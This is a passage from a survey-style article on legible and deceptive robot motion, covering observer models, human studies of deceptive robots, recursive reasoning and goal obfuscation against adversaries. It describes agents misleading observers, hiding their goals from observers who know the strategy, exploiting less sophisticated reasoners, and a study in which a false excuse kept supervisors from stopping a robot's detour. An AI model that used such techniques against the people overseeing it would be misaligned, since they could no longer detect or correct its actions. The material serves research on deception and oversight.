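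With so few players, the share who see intent could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The question also suggested intent to them. Even so, some players found an innocent explanation for the robot's behaviour, although it had an obvious reason to mislead them in this contest.

After the deceptive round, players rated the robot higher as an adversary and trusted it less. Both changes seemed larger among players who thought the deception was intentional, though the adversary rating also rose significantly among the others. One player thought the deception was intentional but trusted the robot no less, because it had not broken any rules.

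### Suspicion or excuse

The grid helps explain why the two studies had such different results. The table shows how belief in concealment grows as the agent climbs, for observers who start with different expectations.

| Belief in concealment at the start | After 1 step up | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 39% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 92% | above 99% |

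A warning about manipulated robots moves an observer towards the bottom row, while two honest practice rounds move a player towards the top row, where people seem to start. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues cite truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something they say seems implausible or incoherent. The theory is about statements, so applying it to a robot's movements is a guess.

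An innocent explanation can account for the same movement as concealment. Suppose the observer gives a 5% chance to concealment and a 10% chance to some mechanical fault that forces the robot to go up first. After five steps up, the fault has a probability of 65% and concealment 33%. The ratio is still two to one because both explanations predict the movement equally well, so watching the robot climb further won't help the observer choose between them. The observer needs to know something else, such as how the robot is built. An arm with many joints can have many mechanical reasons to move oddly, while the hospital robots had few because they could move in four directions across open rooms.

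A ready-made excuse can keep observers from intervening. *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) reports an experiment with 42 people in which 16 of 21 supervisors stopped a robot that made an unexplained detour, but only one of 21 stopped it when it gave a false reason for the detour.

Exaggerating a deceptive movement can reveal the deception. When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to deceive an onlooker with arm movements, one reached for the wrong object without exaggerating, and pointed out that exaggerating would make an opponent in a game suspicious. But an exaggerated reach would fool the standard observer more thoroughly.

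The stakes and who gains also seem to matter. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on a card game with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One robot dealt and played against them, and the other advised them where the winning card was. For half of the people, the advice was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so they lost all their winnings. The two robots then turned to each other and made a celebratory gesture.

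Interviewers never asked about cheating, but 18 of these 24 people brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen said that the adviser had conspired with the dealer to deceive them, and two called it a mistake. Nobody in the other group, which got good advice throughout, mentioned intentions. One wrong tip after nine right ones is weak evidence of a plot, so people must have based their accusations mostly on the context: a large loss, a rival who profited, and the celebration. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show which mattered most. Because the celebration is close to a confession, it would be useful to test a version without it.

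The form of the deception may also affect whether observers suspect concealment or assume a mistake. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviews 16 experiments with deceptive robots, including one in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. People who saw it cheat by an action tended to call this deliberate, while those who heard it announce the wrong result more often blamed a mistake or a design flaw. A misleading route is also an action, which would favour suspicion, but the rules of the game made it obvious what the robot should have done. An observer can recognise a detour as a violation only if they know which route the robot ought to take.

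In another game from the review, people who were more suspicious of the robot were also more inclined to think it was malfunctioning. This is another reason for caution about the "Suspicious" button, since some viewers may have pressed it because the robot looked broken.

Finally, people can recognise a deception without seeing it as a threat. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that teases people as Turkish ice cream sellers do, holding out a cone and pulling it away several times. The 90 participants included in the analysis, who had not been warned about the tricks, rated this handover as much more deceptive than a straightforward one, and also as more enjoyable and engaging. However, they trusted the robot less and felt less safe with it, whether or not they got the cone.

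## Observers who know that the behaviour is meant for them

People who watched the ice cream robot pull the cone away could tell that the movement was meant for them. An observer who knows this can use more than efficiency to interpret the agent's path, because the path also depends on what the agent is trying to make the observer believe. The standard observer model leaves out that motive.

### Who is thinking about whom

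Persiani and Hellström describe the situation in terms of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. "The observer thinks that the robot's goal is G" is a first-order attribution. "The robot thinks that the observer thinks that the robot's goal is G" is a second-order one, which a legible planner needs. (Their paper went online in 2026, but its review of earlier work stops at 2020, so they probably wrote it around then.)

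In their scheme, the robot translates each plan from its own model of the task into the observer's, then into the observer's model of the robot, where it scores legibility. They assume that every plan has exactly one valid description in that last model. If the two models differ too much, the robot may have to explain itself, a case they leave aside.

The robot in this scheme reasons about the observer, but the observer only reasons about the robot's goal. Further levels come from letting each side take the other's reasoning into account:

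- A doing agent takes an efficient path and ignores the observer.
- A literal observer assumes a doing agent and infers its goal. This is the standard observer.
- An informing or misleading agent chooses its path for the effect on a literal observer, as most of the planners described so far do.
- A recursive observer assumes an informing or misleading agent, and works out which goal would have made it choose this path.

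An agent can then plan for the recursive observer, and so on upward.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a formula for climbing one level. Let $P_0(G \mid \xi)$ be the literal observer's belief in goal $G$ after path $\xi$. An informing agent with that goal chooses the path with probability

$$P_1(\xi \mid G) = \frac{P_0(G \mid \xi)^n}{\sum_{\xi'} P_0(G \mid \xi')^n}$$

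The exponent $n$ sets how hard the agent tries to be understood. At $n = 0$ it picks a path at random, and for very large $n$ it always picks the clearest one. The recursive observer applies Bayes' rule to $P_1$.

On the earlier grid with goals A and B, suppose the agent has three ways to reach the top row. The literal observer has $\alpha = 1$, and $n = 2$. A misleading agent follows the same formula, but with belief in the wrong goal in place of belief in the true goal. Neither agent takes path length into account in this example.

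| Path | Literal belief in A | Informing agent going to A takes it | Recursive belief in A, expecting information | Misleading agent going to A takes it | Recursive belief in A, expecting deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step left, then up | 0.88 | 75% | 0.98 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Straight up | 0.50 | 24% | 0.50 | 24% | 0.50 |
| One step right, then up | 0.12 | 1% | 0.02 | 75% | 0.98 |

The literal observer takes a step to the left to mean A. An observer who expects help takes it as even stronger evidence for A, and one who expects a trick takes it to mean B.

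Going straight up remains ambiguous to the recursive observer only because the two goals mirror each other. If a wall stands to the right of the start, the agent can only go left or up. An agent going to B then has no better move than up, while an informing agent going to A would usually have gone left. After seeing the agent go up, the recursive observer's belief in A therefore falls to 0.20, while the literal observer's stays at 0.50. People often make this kind of inference from speech, as when a friend says he ate some of the pizza and they conclude that he left some.

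### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues tested whether people take the first step up these levels when they are the agents. In one experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on the task performance of a partner who would see their moves but did not know the goal.

For two of the goals, people could choose between a route that at first also suited another goal and one that distinguished the true goal. People who were showing their goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, against 1.05 for people who were just doing the task (F(1, 57) = 16.17, p < 0.001), even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing their goal swerved on the way there in more trials (0.83 on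 average against 0.26, p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that they were trying to signal a direct approach. A planner that used this model to interpret people's behaviour would miss that signal.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which made eight possible sets of rules. Both groups knew the rules, but people in one group had a partner who had to learn them by watching. They walked over more of the safe colours and revisited tiles far more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the other group.

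Doubling back has no effect on the standard observer's belief. Ho and colleagues' literal observer compares each move with the alternatives available at that point, using the best value attainable after each move. These terms do not cancel along the path, so every repetition adds evidence. An informing planner would therefore loop for their literal observer but not for the standard one, even if both had the same goals and the same $\alpha$.

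Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the 464 recorded walks from the tile experiment to new participants, one walk each, and asked which colours were safe. They told half of these observers that the person knew about them and was trying to show them the colours. The other half got no such information.

Watching walks intended as demonstrations multiplied observers' odds of answering correctly by 1.5 (p < 0.001). Telling observers about the intention multiplied the odds by only 1.14 (p < 0.05). The paper describes both figures as increases in accuracy, but they are odds ratios from a logistic regression. Most of the benefit came from the agent's behaviour rather than from observers knowing its purpose. However, the experiment may understate the effect of that knowledge, since observers who weren't told could have guessed that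 they were watching a demonstration.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) also tested whether the instruction's effect differed between the two kinds of walk, and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.52). So there is no evidence that observers did worse when the researchers wrongly told them that someone just doing the task was teaching.

Their other experiment tested more directly whether people plan for an observer who reads intentions. The grid had green tiles that could throw the player two squares forward, over a dangerous one. This worked three times in four on "strong" rounds and once in four on "weak" rounds. Of the 80 players, 41 had to show a partner which kind of round it was.

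Observers who read intentions learn more from a dangerous jump than from a safe one, because nobody would risk it with weak tiles, while observers who only count outcomes learn the same amount from both. People who were demonstrating jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps were risky (both p < 0.0001). Their demonstrations more than doubled the odds that new observers would answer correctly. Telling those observers about the intention to demonstrate made no difference this time (p = 0.90), perhaps because they only had to choose between two answers.

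Knowing that an action is meant for them can matter more to observers when the action is odd. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidying a table brought a block into contact with some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds explored similar blocks more if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had silently placed the block on the paperclips or dropped it there by accident. Three-year-olds did not show this difference. Placing a block on paperclips does not help tidy the table, so a literal observer has to treat it as a slip.

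### Taking a doer for a teacher

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reverse the roles of legible planning: a person acts, and a robot observes to learn what the person wants. The robot can read the person's behaviour literally or, in their term, pedagogically, as a lesson. Milli and Dragan work out which mistake is safer when the robot doesn't know whether the person is trying to inform it or just acting.

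In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially believes there is a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. The probability falls to 1/3 if the robot reads this behaviour literally and to 0 if it reads it as a lesson. The paper doesn't quantify the resulting errors, so the table gives a separate calculation of the average squared error of the robot's belief.

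| | Literal robot | Recursive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Doing person | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Teaching person | 0.06 | 0 |

Reading a doer as a teacher is the worst combination, and reading a teacher as a doer is nearly harmless.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in any game where both sides have the same payoff. Let $U$ be that payoff, $D$ and $T$ the doing and teaching person, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the literal and recursive robot. Then

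$$U(T, R_1) \ge U(T, R_0) \ge U(D, R_0) \ge U(D, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher. The middle one holds because, when the robot is literal, a teacher does at least as well as a doer, which is the point of teaching. The last holds because $R_0$ is the best response to a doer. The ordering can hold even if the person is quite irrational, as long as teaching is no worse than doing. But it requires the robot to respond perfectly to the person it assumes, and real people to behave like one of the two models.

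The recursive robot did less well with real people than the proof suggested. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the walks from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As expected, a recursive robot watching people who were just doing the task did significantly worse than a literal robot watching people who were trying to teach. But when people were trying to teach, the recursive robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one. It did better than the literal robot in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly.

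One reason is that some people who try to teach don't manage it, or don't teach in the way the model predicts. The doing model described 30% of the people in the teaching group better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the recursive robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The recursive robot would still have beaten the literal robot at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in some other way.

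A more accurate model of people did not improve the recursive robot's guesses about the rules, even though the model, a half-and-half mixture of doing and teaching, predicted the teachers' moves far better than either alone. Milli and Dragan use a toy example to show how better predictions can fail to improve inference. Of two models, one gives the observed actions four times the probability that the other does, yet gives the true objectives behind them a lower joint probability, 1/8 against 4/27. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second number, which would refute the point, but the data it lists give 4/27.) The model that predicted actions better was more accurate on actions that revealed the objective under either model.

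### Swapping the roles

In legible planning, the robot acts and the person interprets, and the robot's designer can't choose how the person will do so. The proof still applies, because it doesn't depend on which of the two is the machine. Informing is at least as good as doing with a literal observer, by the middle inequality, and with a recursive observer, by the two ends of the chain. In the grass table, the teaching row has the smaller error in both columns. A robot can therefore gain from legible behaviour whether or not the person suspects that it is trying to be legible.

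Ho and colleagues' observers fit this conclusion, since showing helped them whether or not the researchers had told them about it. But the conclusion holds only if observers draw correct inferences given the agent they assume, and viewers of Dragan and Srinivasa's widest path thought the dot was heading for neither goal. The shared payoff must also include a penalty for the longer path. The proof doesn't cover a recursive observer who expects a more emphatic lesson than the robot gives.

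It also does not cover a robot that goes one level further and plans for a recursive observer. Such a robot may leave information for the observer to infer, as the friend with the pizza did, and a literal observer will not infer it. On the walled grid, the robot could expect the observer to assign B a probability of 0.80 after a straight climb, but a literal observer would assign it only 0.50.

### An observer with a copy of the planner

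With an adversary, the agent and observer have opposed payoffs, and the ordering no longer holds. The misleading agent in the first table does very well against the literal observer and very badly against the recursive one.

A particularly dangerous recursive observer has a copy of the agent's planning program. In the attack Sreedharan and colleagues describe, the adversary runs the program with each candidate as the true goal and compares the resulting signals with the ones it received. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, and only one goal reproduces the signals, the adversary has found the goal. A *k*-ambiguous plan offers no protection in that case, even though its signals fit at least *k* goals. Unlike the observers who learned from earlier journeys, this adversary needs no record of the agent's past behaviour, so it can find the goal on a first encounter.

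Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their plans assume an observer without access to the program, and suggested adding random noise to the search. Noise slows an adversary who has the program but may not stop them, because they can run the program many times for each goal and count how often the observed signals appear. If the signals appear in 30% of runs for one goal and 3% for another, and the adversary first thought the two goals equally likely, the probability they assign to the first rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

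To be secure, the signals must be equally likely under each of the *k* goals, so the later planner copies the signals of a goal drawn at random from the *k*. The adversary may know the whole procedure but must not be able to predict or recover the random draws. The sensor must also be coarse enough that plans ending at different goals can produce the same complete record.

An agent that hides its goal on one occasion may still reveal it over several. Suppose there are five candidate goals and *k* is 3, and the agent pursues the same goal twice, each time with two new decoys drawn at random. If the signals rule out everything else, the adversary can discard any goal that wasn't possible both times. Each of the four false goals has a one in four chance of remaining, so on average one is left. There is a one in six chance that none is left, in which case the adversary knows the goal. The agent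 can prevent this by keeping the same decoys as long as it keeps the same goal.

### One level too deep

Always assuming a recursive observer as a precaution can backfire in an adversarial setting, because each further level of recursion reverses the agent's move. On the open grid, an agent going to A steps right to mislead a literal observer. If it expects a recursive observer who has seen through that trick, it should step left, towards A. The recursive observer's belief in A is then 0.02. If the observer is actually literal, its belief in A is 0.88 after the step left but would have been 0.12 after a step right, so overestimating the observer by one level gives a regret of 0.76. Underestimating it by one level gives a regret of 0.96. An agent that is wrong by two levels makes the right move by accident.

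The observer favours goal A at every cooperative level in that table, so a mismatch between those levels changes only how strongly it believes in A.

An agent that correctly reasons deeper than its observer can exploit the difference for a long time. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) studies this in a repeated ultimatum game, where a sender offers to split a sum and a receiver accepts or rejects. A sender that reasons more deeply than the receiver simulates how the receiver will interpret each offer. It first gives up some immediate reward to make offers that mislead the receiver about what kind of sender it is. It then profits from the false belief through behaviour the receiver cannot detect as strategic. The paper reports a similar pattern in a zero-sum game. It proposes anomaly detection as a defence, since a receiver who cannot model the deeper sender may still notice that the sender's behaviour doesn't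 fit any sender it can model.

How many levels of reasoning a planner needs also depends on what each side knows about the other's knowledge. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), players belong to a red or a blue team and conceal their role. An action can expose a red player who has seen a piece called the general, but only if the blue player knows that red can see the general. The deceivers in this paper stop at second-order reasoning, in line with earlier work that found limited benefit in going deeper. That finding concerns average success against opponents who reason less deeply, and an agent can still fail if it misjudges a particular observer.

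### What an equilibrium promises

Game theory removes the need to choose a level of reasoning. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Each strategy already takes the other into account, so reasoning one level further gives neither side a reason to change.

In the cooperative case, one can look for an equilibrium by repeating the recursion until the beliefs stop changing. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that this process converges when the numbers of goals and actions are finite. With $n = 1$, the literal beliefs in the first table are already an equilibrium, since the recursive observer arrives at the same 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Other equilibria are possible. If the agent had no reason to prefer shorter paths, it and the observer would understand each other just as well with a convention that left means B. Starting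 the recursion from a doing agent selects the convention that a newcomer would guess, so the result still depends on the assumption about efficiency.

In the adversarial case, adding levels of reasoning makes the agent's choice alternate between right and left. An equilibrium ends this cycle by making the agent's behaviour uninformative, as the even mix of lies and honesty did in the repeated-deception game. On the grid, the agent can move straight up whichever goal it has, provided that the observer would not treat a step to either side as evidence of its goal. Then, until the agent turns, neither a copy of the planner nor a record of earlier journeys helps the observer infer the goal.

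This protection holds against an observer who knows the strategy. For the strategies to be an equilibrium, both sides must also agree on the candidate goals, their prior probabilities and what each side stands to gain. The hidden-role paper explicitly assumes, for example, that every player knows how each role behaves, but someone meeting a robot for the first time has no such knowledge.

By playing the equilibrium, the agent also gives up whatever it could have gained from a less sophisticated observer. A literal observer's belief in A stays at 0.50 during the straight climb, while one step to the right would have lowered it to 0.12. If only belief counts, the regret is 0.38. That would have been a real loss with Dragan and colleagues' viewers, who kept trusting the robot after it had lied to them more than once.

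## Planning without trusting one observer model

If a planner can't count on the shared knowledge that an equilibrium requires, it can still rely less on a guess about the observer. It can learn the observer model from data or look for a plan that does reasonably well with several different observers.

### Learning from people's guesses

Researchers usually test a legible planner by showing people its motions and asking which goal the robot is heading for. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, point out that the same answers could train the observer model. If 70% of viewers think a robot is reaching for the left cube and 30% for the right one, the model should learn to reproduce those percentages. People can judge illegible motions as well as legible ones, so the training doesn't require demonstrations of legible movement.

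SLOT-V scores each goal $g$ by adding up values along the path $\gamma$, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$O(\gamma, g) = \int_\gamma V_\theta(r - g)\, dt, \qquad P(g \mid \gamma) = \frac{e^{O(\gamma, g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{O(\gamma, g')}}$$

Here $r$ is a position on the path, and $V_\theta$ is a neural network that rates how strongly that position suggests the goal. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the probabilities come close to the viewers' percentages. SLOT-V uses gradients to change only the observer model, whereas a legible planner uses them to change only the path.

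The network replaces both the cost function and $\alpha$. It rates one goal at a time, so the model also works in scenes with a new arrangement or number of goals. Robots that learn a complete legible policy from people's feedback usually need retraining when the scene changes.

Wallkötter and colleagues tested SLOT-V in simulation, without human participants. They generated 100,000 random paths for a robot arm above a desk, in 250 scenes with two, three, five or six cubes. They labelled the paths with four hand-written formulas, including the 2013 legibility score and the version that allows for the observer's viewpoint. They then trained a separate network for each formula and tested it on three sets of 10,000 new paths. The table gives the average accuracy over ten repetitions.

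| Formula that supplied the labels | Familiar scenes | New cube positions | Four or eight cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 legibility score | 93.8% | 89.5% | 92.2% |
| Viewpoint version | 91.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| EffDist | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| FastApp | 97.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |

T-REX, an older method that learns from rankings of pairs of paths, reached between 75% and 88% on the same tests.

The learned model therefore transfers well to new scenes. One kind of network learned several quite different observers, which gives some hope that it could learn human observers too. The tests can't show that the learned model is better than a hand-written formula, because the formulas were the standard it had to match. The tests also didn't cover transfer to a new observer. Training a network on one formula and testing it on another would have been a simple first check.

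The main obstacle is the amount of data required. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 different paths to reach 80% accuracy, and T-REX needed ten times as many. With 20 viewers for each path, 10,000 paths would require 200,000 guesses. For cases where safety matters, Wallkötter and colleagues also suggest keeping an explicit formula and learning only some of its parameters. This should require far less data too.

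SLOT-V also cannot represent some observers. It adds up values along the path, so the order of the positions doesn't affect the score. For example, five seconds beside B followed by five beside A scores the same as the reverse. The model could imitate viewers who judge by how long the robot spends on each side, but not those who judge by its last movement or keep their first impression. It also has no "neither goal" option, and a survey that asked people only to choose between the cubes would provide no data for one.

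### Language models in place of viewers

A language model could replace people as a much cheaper source of guesses, if its guesses were like theirs. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) wrote 20 short descriptions of robot behaviour and asked GPT-4 and 100 participants whether a human observer would find the behaviour, for example, legible or obfuscatory. GPT-4's answers were close to the participants' answers.

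The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot. The right answer was now "Can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. When 20 people watched a blurred video of a real robot, 75% of them gave that answer. Irrelevant details also lowered GPT-4's accuracy. A planner that used GPT-4 as its observer model could therefore badly misjudge an observer with a limited view.

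GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models' judgments come closer to people's. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed people and models a player collecting keys in a maze to reach one of four gems, and asked how likely each gem was to be the goal. There were five versions of the rules, with 20 people recruited for each. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's average ratings. The last column gives the correlation between two halves of the participants.

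| Rules | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door of its colour | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Keys can be used again | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Keys open doors of another colour | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Two players work together | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, except when keys were reusable. In one maze with reusable keys, people saw that one key could now unlock the way to two gems and rated both about equally likely, while o3 still favoured one.

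LIRAS, Ying and colleagues' own system, was more consistent. A small vision-language model turns the pictures and instructions into a formal description of the maze, the rules and the goals. A separate program then infers the goal by assuming a Boltzmann agent. When the same vision-language model inferred the goal itself from that description, its correlations with people fell to between −0.11 and 0.57. LIRAS therefore saves the designer from writing the rules and goals by hand, but it still relies on the standard efficiency assumption. The mazes did not test that assumption against deception, where it is weakest, because none of the players was trying to mislead anyone.

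The results from 2026 are mixed. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models two psychological tests. The first tests whether viewers attribute intentions to animated triangles based on movement alone, and the models attributed less intention than typical adults do. The second tests whether people take account of what someone else can see. Without written-out reasoning, the models failed to do so in 78% of trials, though reasoning helped several of them considerably. No model came closest to typical adults on both tests. If a model with these weaknesses stood in for the observer, it might miss the intention behind a detour or fail to account for the observer's blocked view.

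Better visual perception alone would not solve the problem. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) checked whether seven models could perceive the visual information needed to answer 200 questions about videos. Six of them passed 70.5% to 86% of these checks, but their accuracy on the questions was 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower.

Hand-built observer models can still match people well. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people judged the goals and relationships of agents in 100 animations, with 20 people rating each animation. Their goal judgments were consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between halves of the group. The model that best matched people combined inverse planning with a physics simulation.

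A stand-in for human observers needs to agree with people, not just with another model of people. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.94 between a system built on GPT-4o and an ideal Bayesian observer, but has no human answers for the task. It infers that the system matches human intuition because a similar Bayesian observer did so in earlier experiments. This inference is little help when planning for people who might not reason like a Bayesian observer.

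### People missing from the data

Even a model that fits its data perfectly describes only the people who supplied the data. Ying and colleagues excluded 13 participants who had rated every gem as likely. These people may have been careless, but a model fitted to the rest can't represent an observer who is genuinely that undecided. Online volunteers who have just completed a tutorial may also interpret a robot's actions differently from a child, or from someone who has worked beside the robot for a year.

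Differences among the viewers in the data can also be a problem. A planner that maximises SLOT-V's probability for the true goal maximises the share of viewers who would guess correctly. It will choose a path that confuses a minority if enough of the others find it slightly clearer, even though the robot may then meet someone from that minority.

### Three ways to plan for several observers

Instead of combining observers into one model, a planner can keep a list of possible observers and score each plan with all of them. Let $U(\pi, o)$ again be the result of plan $\pi$ with observer $o$. One criterion is the best average, with each observer weighted by its probability:

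$$\max_\pi \sum_o P(o)\, U(\pi, o)$$

Another is the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_o U(\pi, o)$$

The planner can also aim for the least worst-case regret, which compares each plan with the best one for the same observer:

$$\min_\pi \max_o \left[\max_{\pi'} U(\pi', o) - U(\pi, o)\right]$$

The exaggerating agent on the grid, whose goal is A, can stop exaggerating at (−1,1) or continue to (−9,1), far beyond A's column. One possible observer considers only A and B, while the other also considers "neither goal". Their beliefs in A are the ones calculated earlier for $\alpha = 1$.

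| Path | Observer ignores "neither" | Observer considers "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Short path to (−1,1) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Long detour to (−9,1) | above 0.999 | 0.02 |

The worst case favours the short path, with 0.87 against 0.02. The average depends on the probability $p$ that the observer ignores "neither goal". With that observer, the detour gains about 0.12 over the short path. With the other, it loses about 0.85. The detour therefore has the better average only if

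$$0.12\,p > 0.85\,(1 - p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 0.88. A planner that was 90% sure would choose the detour, and one person in ten would then be almost certain that the agent was not going to A.

Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on path cost has much the same effect as the worst-case criterion here, but doesn't require a list of observers. Like the average criterion, *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* uses a weighted sum, but it weights observers who are all present at once by their motives, rather than weighting possible observers by their probabilities.

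Minimising worst-case regret also favours the short path in this example. It leads to a different choice from maximising the worst-case score when no plan works on one of the observers. Suppose an agent going to A wants the observer to believe it is heading for B while it climbs to the top row. It can climb straight up, or first take one or four steps to the right. Its score is the observer's belief in B minus 0.02 for each extra step. The observer may have $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 4$, or its belief may stay at 0.5 whatever the agent does.

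| Route | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 4$ | Can't be misled | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 12 steps | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.628 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 18 steps | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.633 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Each criterion selects a different route. The worst case is always the observer who can't be misled, so planning for it means taking the ten-step route and not attempting deception. The 18-step route has the best average, by a narrow margin. Minimising regret leads to the 12-step route, because its short detour wastes few steps if the observer can't be misled and still works fairly well on the others.

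### Hiding a goal from someone who knows the strategy

In *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020) plan for an agent to get as close as possible to its destination before an observer can be certain where it is going, even if the observer knows the agent's strategy.

The strategy is a set of paths $P$ that includes at least one path to every destination. Once the agent has a destination, it chooses at random among the paths that lead there. A path gives away its destination as soon as every path in $P$ that fits the observations leads to the same place. The cost still to travel from that point is the path's disclosing distance. Let $\lambda(P)$ be the largest disclosing distance in the set. Each path also has a cost ratio, its cost divided by that of the shortest path to the same destination, and $C(P)$ is the largest of these ratios. Bernardini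 and colleagues solve two problems:

$$C_{\min}(d) = \min_{P:\ \lambda(P) \le d} C(P), \qquad \lambda_{\min}(c) = \min_{P:\ C(P) \le c} \lambda(P)$$

The first finds the minimum-cost strategy that keeps the disclosing distance within $d$. The second finds the smallest disclosing distance the agent can achieve when no path may have a cost above $c$ times the minimum.

Neither problem includes an observer's $\alpha$, prior or cost function. The guarantee also covers an observer who learns the paths from earlier journeys, so the planner needs no model of how the observer learns.

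An agent needs to plan its paths to all the possible destinations together. In one example on a ten-by-ten grid, an earlier method planned the path to each of four destinations separately, making each as ambiguous as possible. Once the observer had learned those four paths, the agent's first step gave away one of the destinations. When the paths were planned together under the same cost limit, that destination stayed hidden for four steps.

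On the grid with goals A and B, an agent that always climbs to (0,5) first has four steps left when its goal becomes certain. No strategy can guarantee fewer, because the goals are ten steps apart and the last point shared by two paths must be at least five steps from one of the goals. Bernardini and colleagues prove that every map has such a limit, and that the agent can reach this limit if its paths are allowed to be long enough.

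If we add a third goal, D, at (5,7), two steps above B, the agent can hide whether it is heading for B or D until the last step, because (5,6) is next to both. No cell is next to both A and another goal. To hide A equally well, the agent must sometimes walk to (−4,5), right beside A, and then cross the grid to B or D. Going to B that way takes 20 steps instead of 10. The table shows the strategy with the fewest steps for each disclosing distance.

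| Steps left when the goal becomes certain, at most | Longest path compared with the shortest possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.8 times |
| 0 | 2.0 times |

The path to A itself never gets longer. The agent pays for A's protection on its trips to the other goals.

Bernardini and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off on grids of up to 200 by 200 cells and on city maps. The cost often dropped sharply once a slightly larger disclosing distance allowed a lower-cost fork. On the largest grids with 12 destinations, the calculation took less than four minutes on average.

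### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is only about certainty, and an observer can be confident of the goal well before being certain. Suppose the agent follows the strategy in the bottom row of the table and is at (−4,5). It always passes through this point when its goal is A, and half the time when its goal is B or D. If the three goals were equally likely at the start, an observer who knows the strategy will now give A a probability of 0.5.

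A standard observer with $\alpha = 1$ knows nothing about the strategy and gives A a probability above 0.999. If the agent is going to A, this observer is right and may act on that belief. Random trips past A don't make it less confident, because it doesn't know about them. A planner meant to hide the goal from both observers must also account for the standard one.

Bernardini and colleagues allow for places where the observer can't see the agent, and convert the map into one that contains only the visible places, which loses information about timing. In one of their examples, an agent on a hidden route fails to appear at a visible junction after two steps. An observer who knows the possible paths and keeps time could then work out the destination with two steps left, but the paper gives this number, the disclosing distance, as one. Treating every place as visible avoids this error, though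 it usually makes concealment harder.

Later work extends the idea from destinations to transit points, the places an agent visits along the way. *On the Transit Obfuscation Problem* (2024) requires the first $m$ steps of a path to be the same for at least $k$ possible transit points, each at least a distance $\ell$ from the others. If this holds for the whole path, even an adversary with the agent's program and a full record of its movements can't tell which point the agent meant to visit. A final destination can't have this protection because the path ends there.

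Another approach limits the damage if the observer model is wrong. In *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026), an agent hides its intention while staying within a set distance of a reference path. The planner uses its model of the adversary only to estimate how much the agent reveals, and the paper leaves open how the agent could check that estimate in practice. If the estimate is wrong, the agent still stays within the set distance but may reveal its intention.

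### Observers missing from the list

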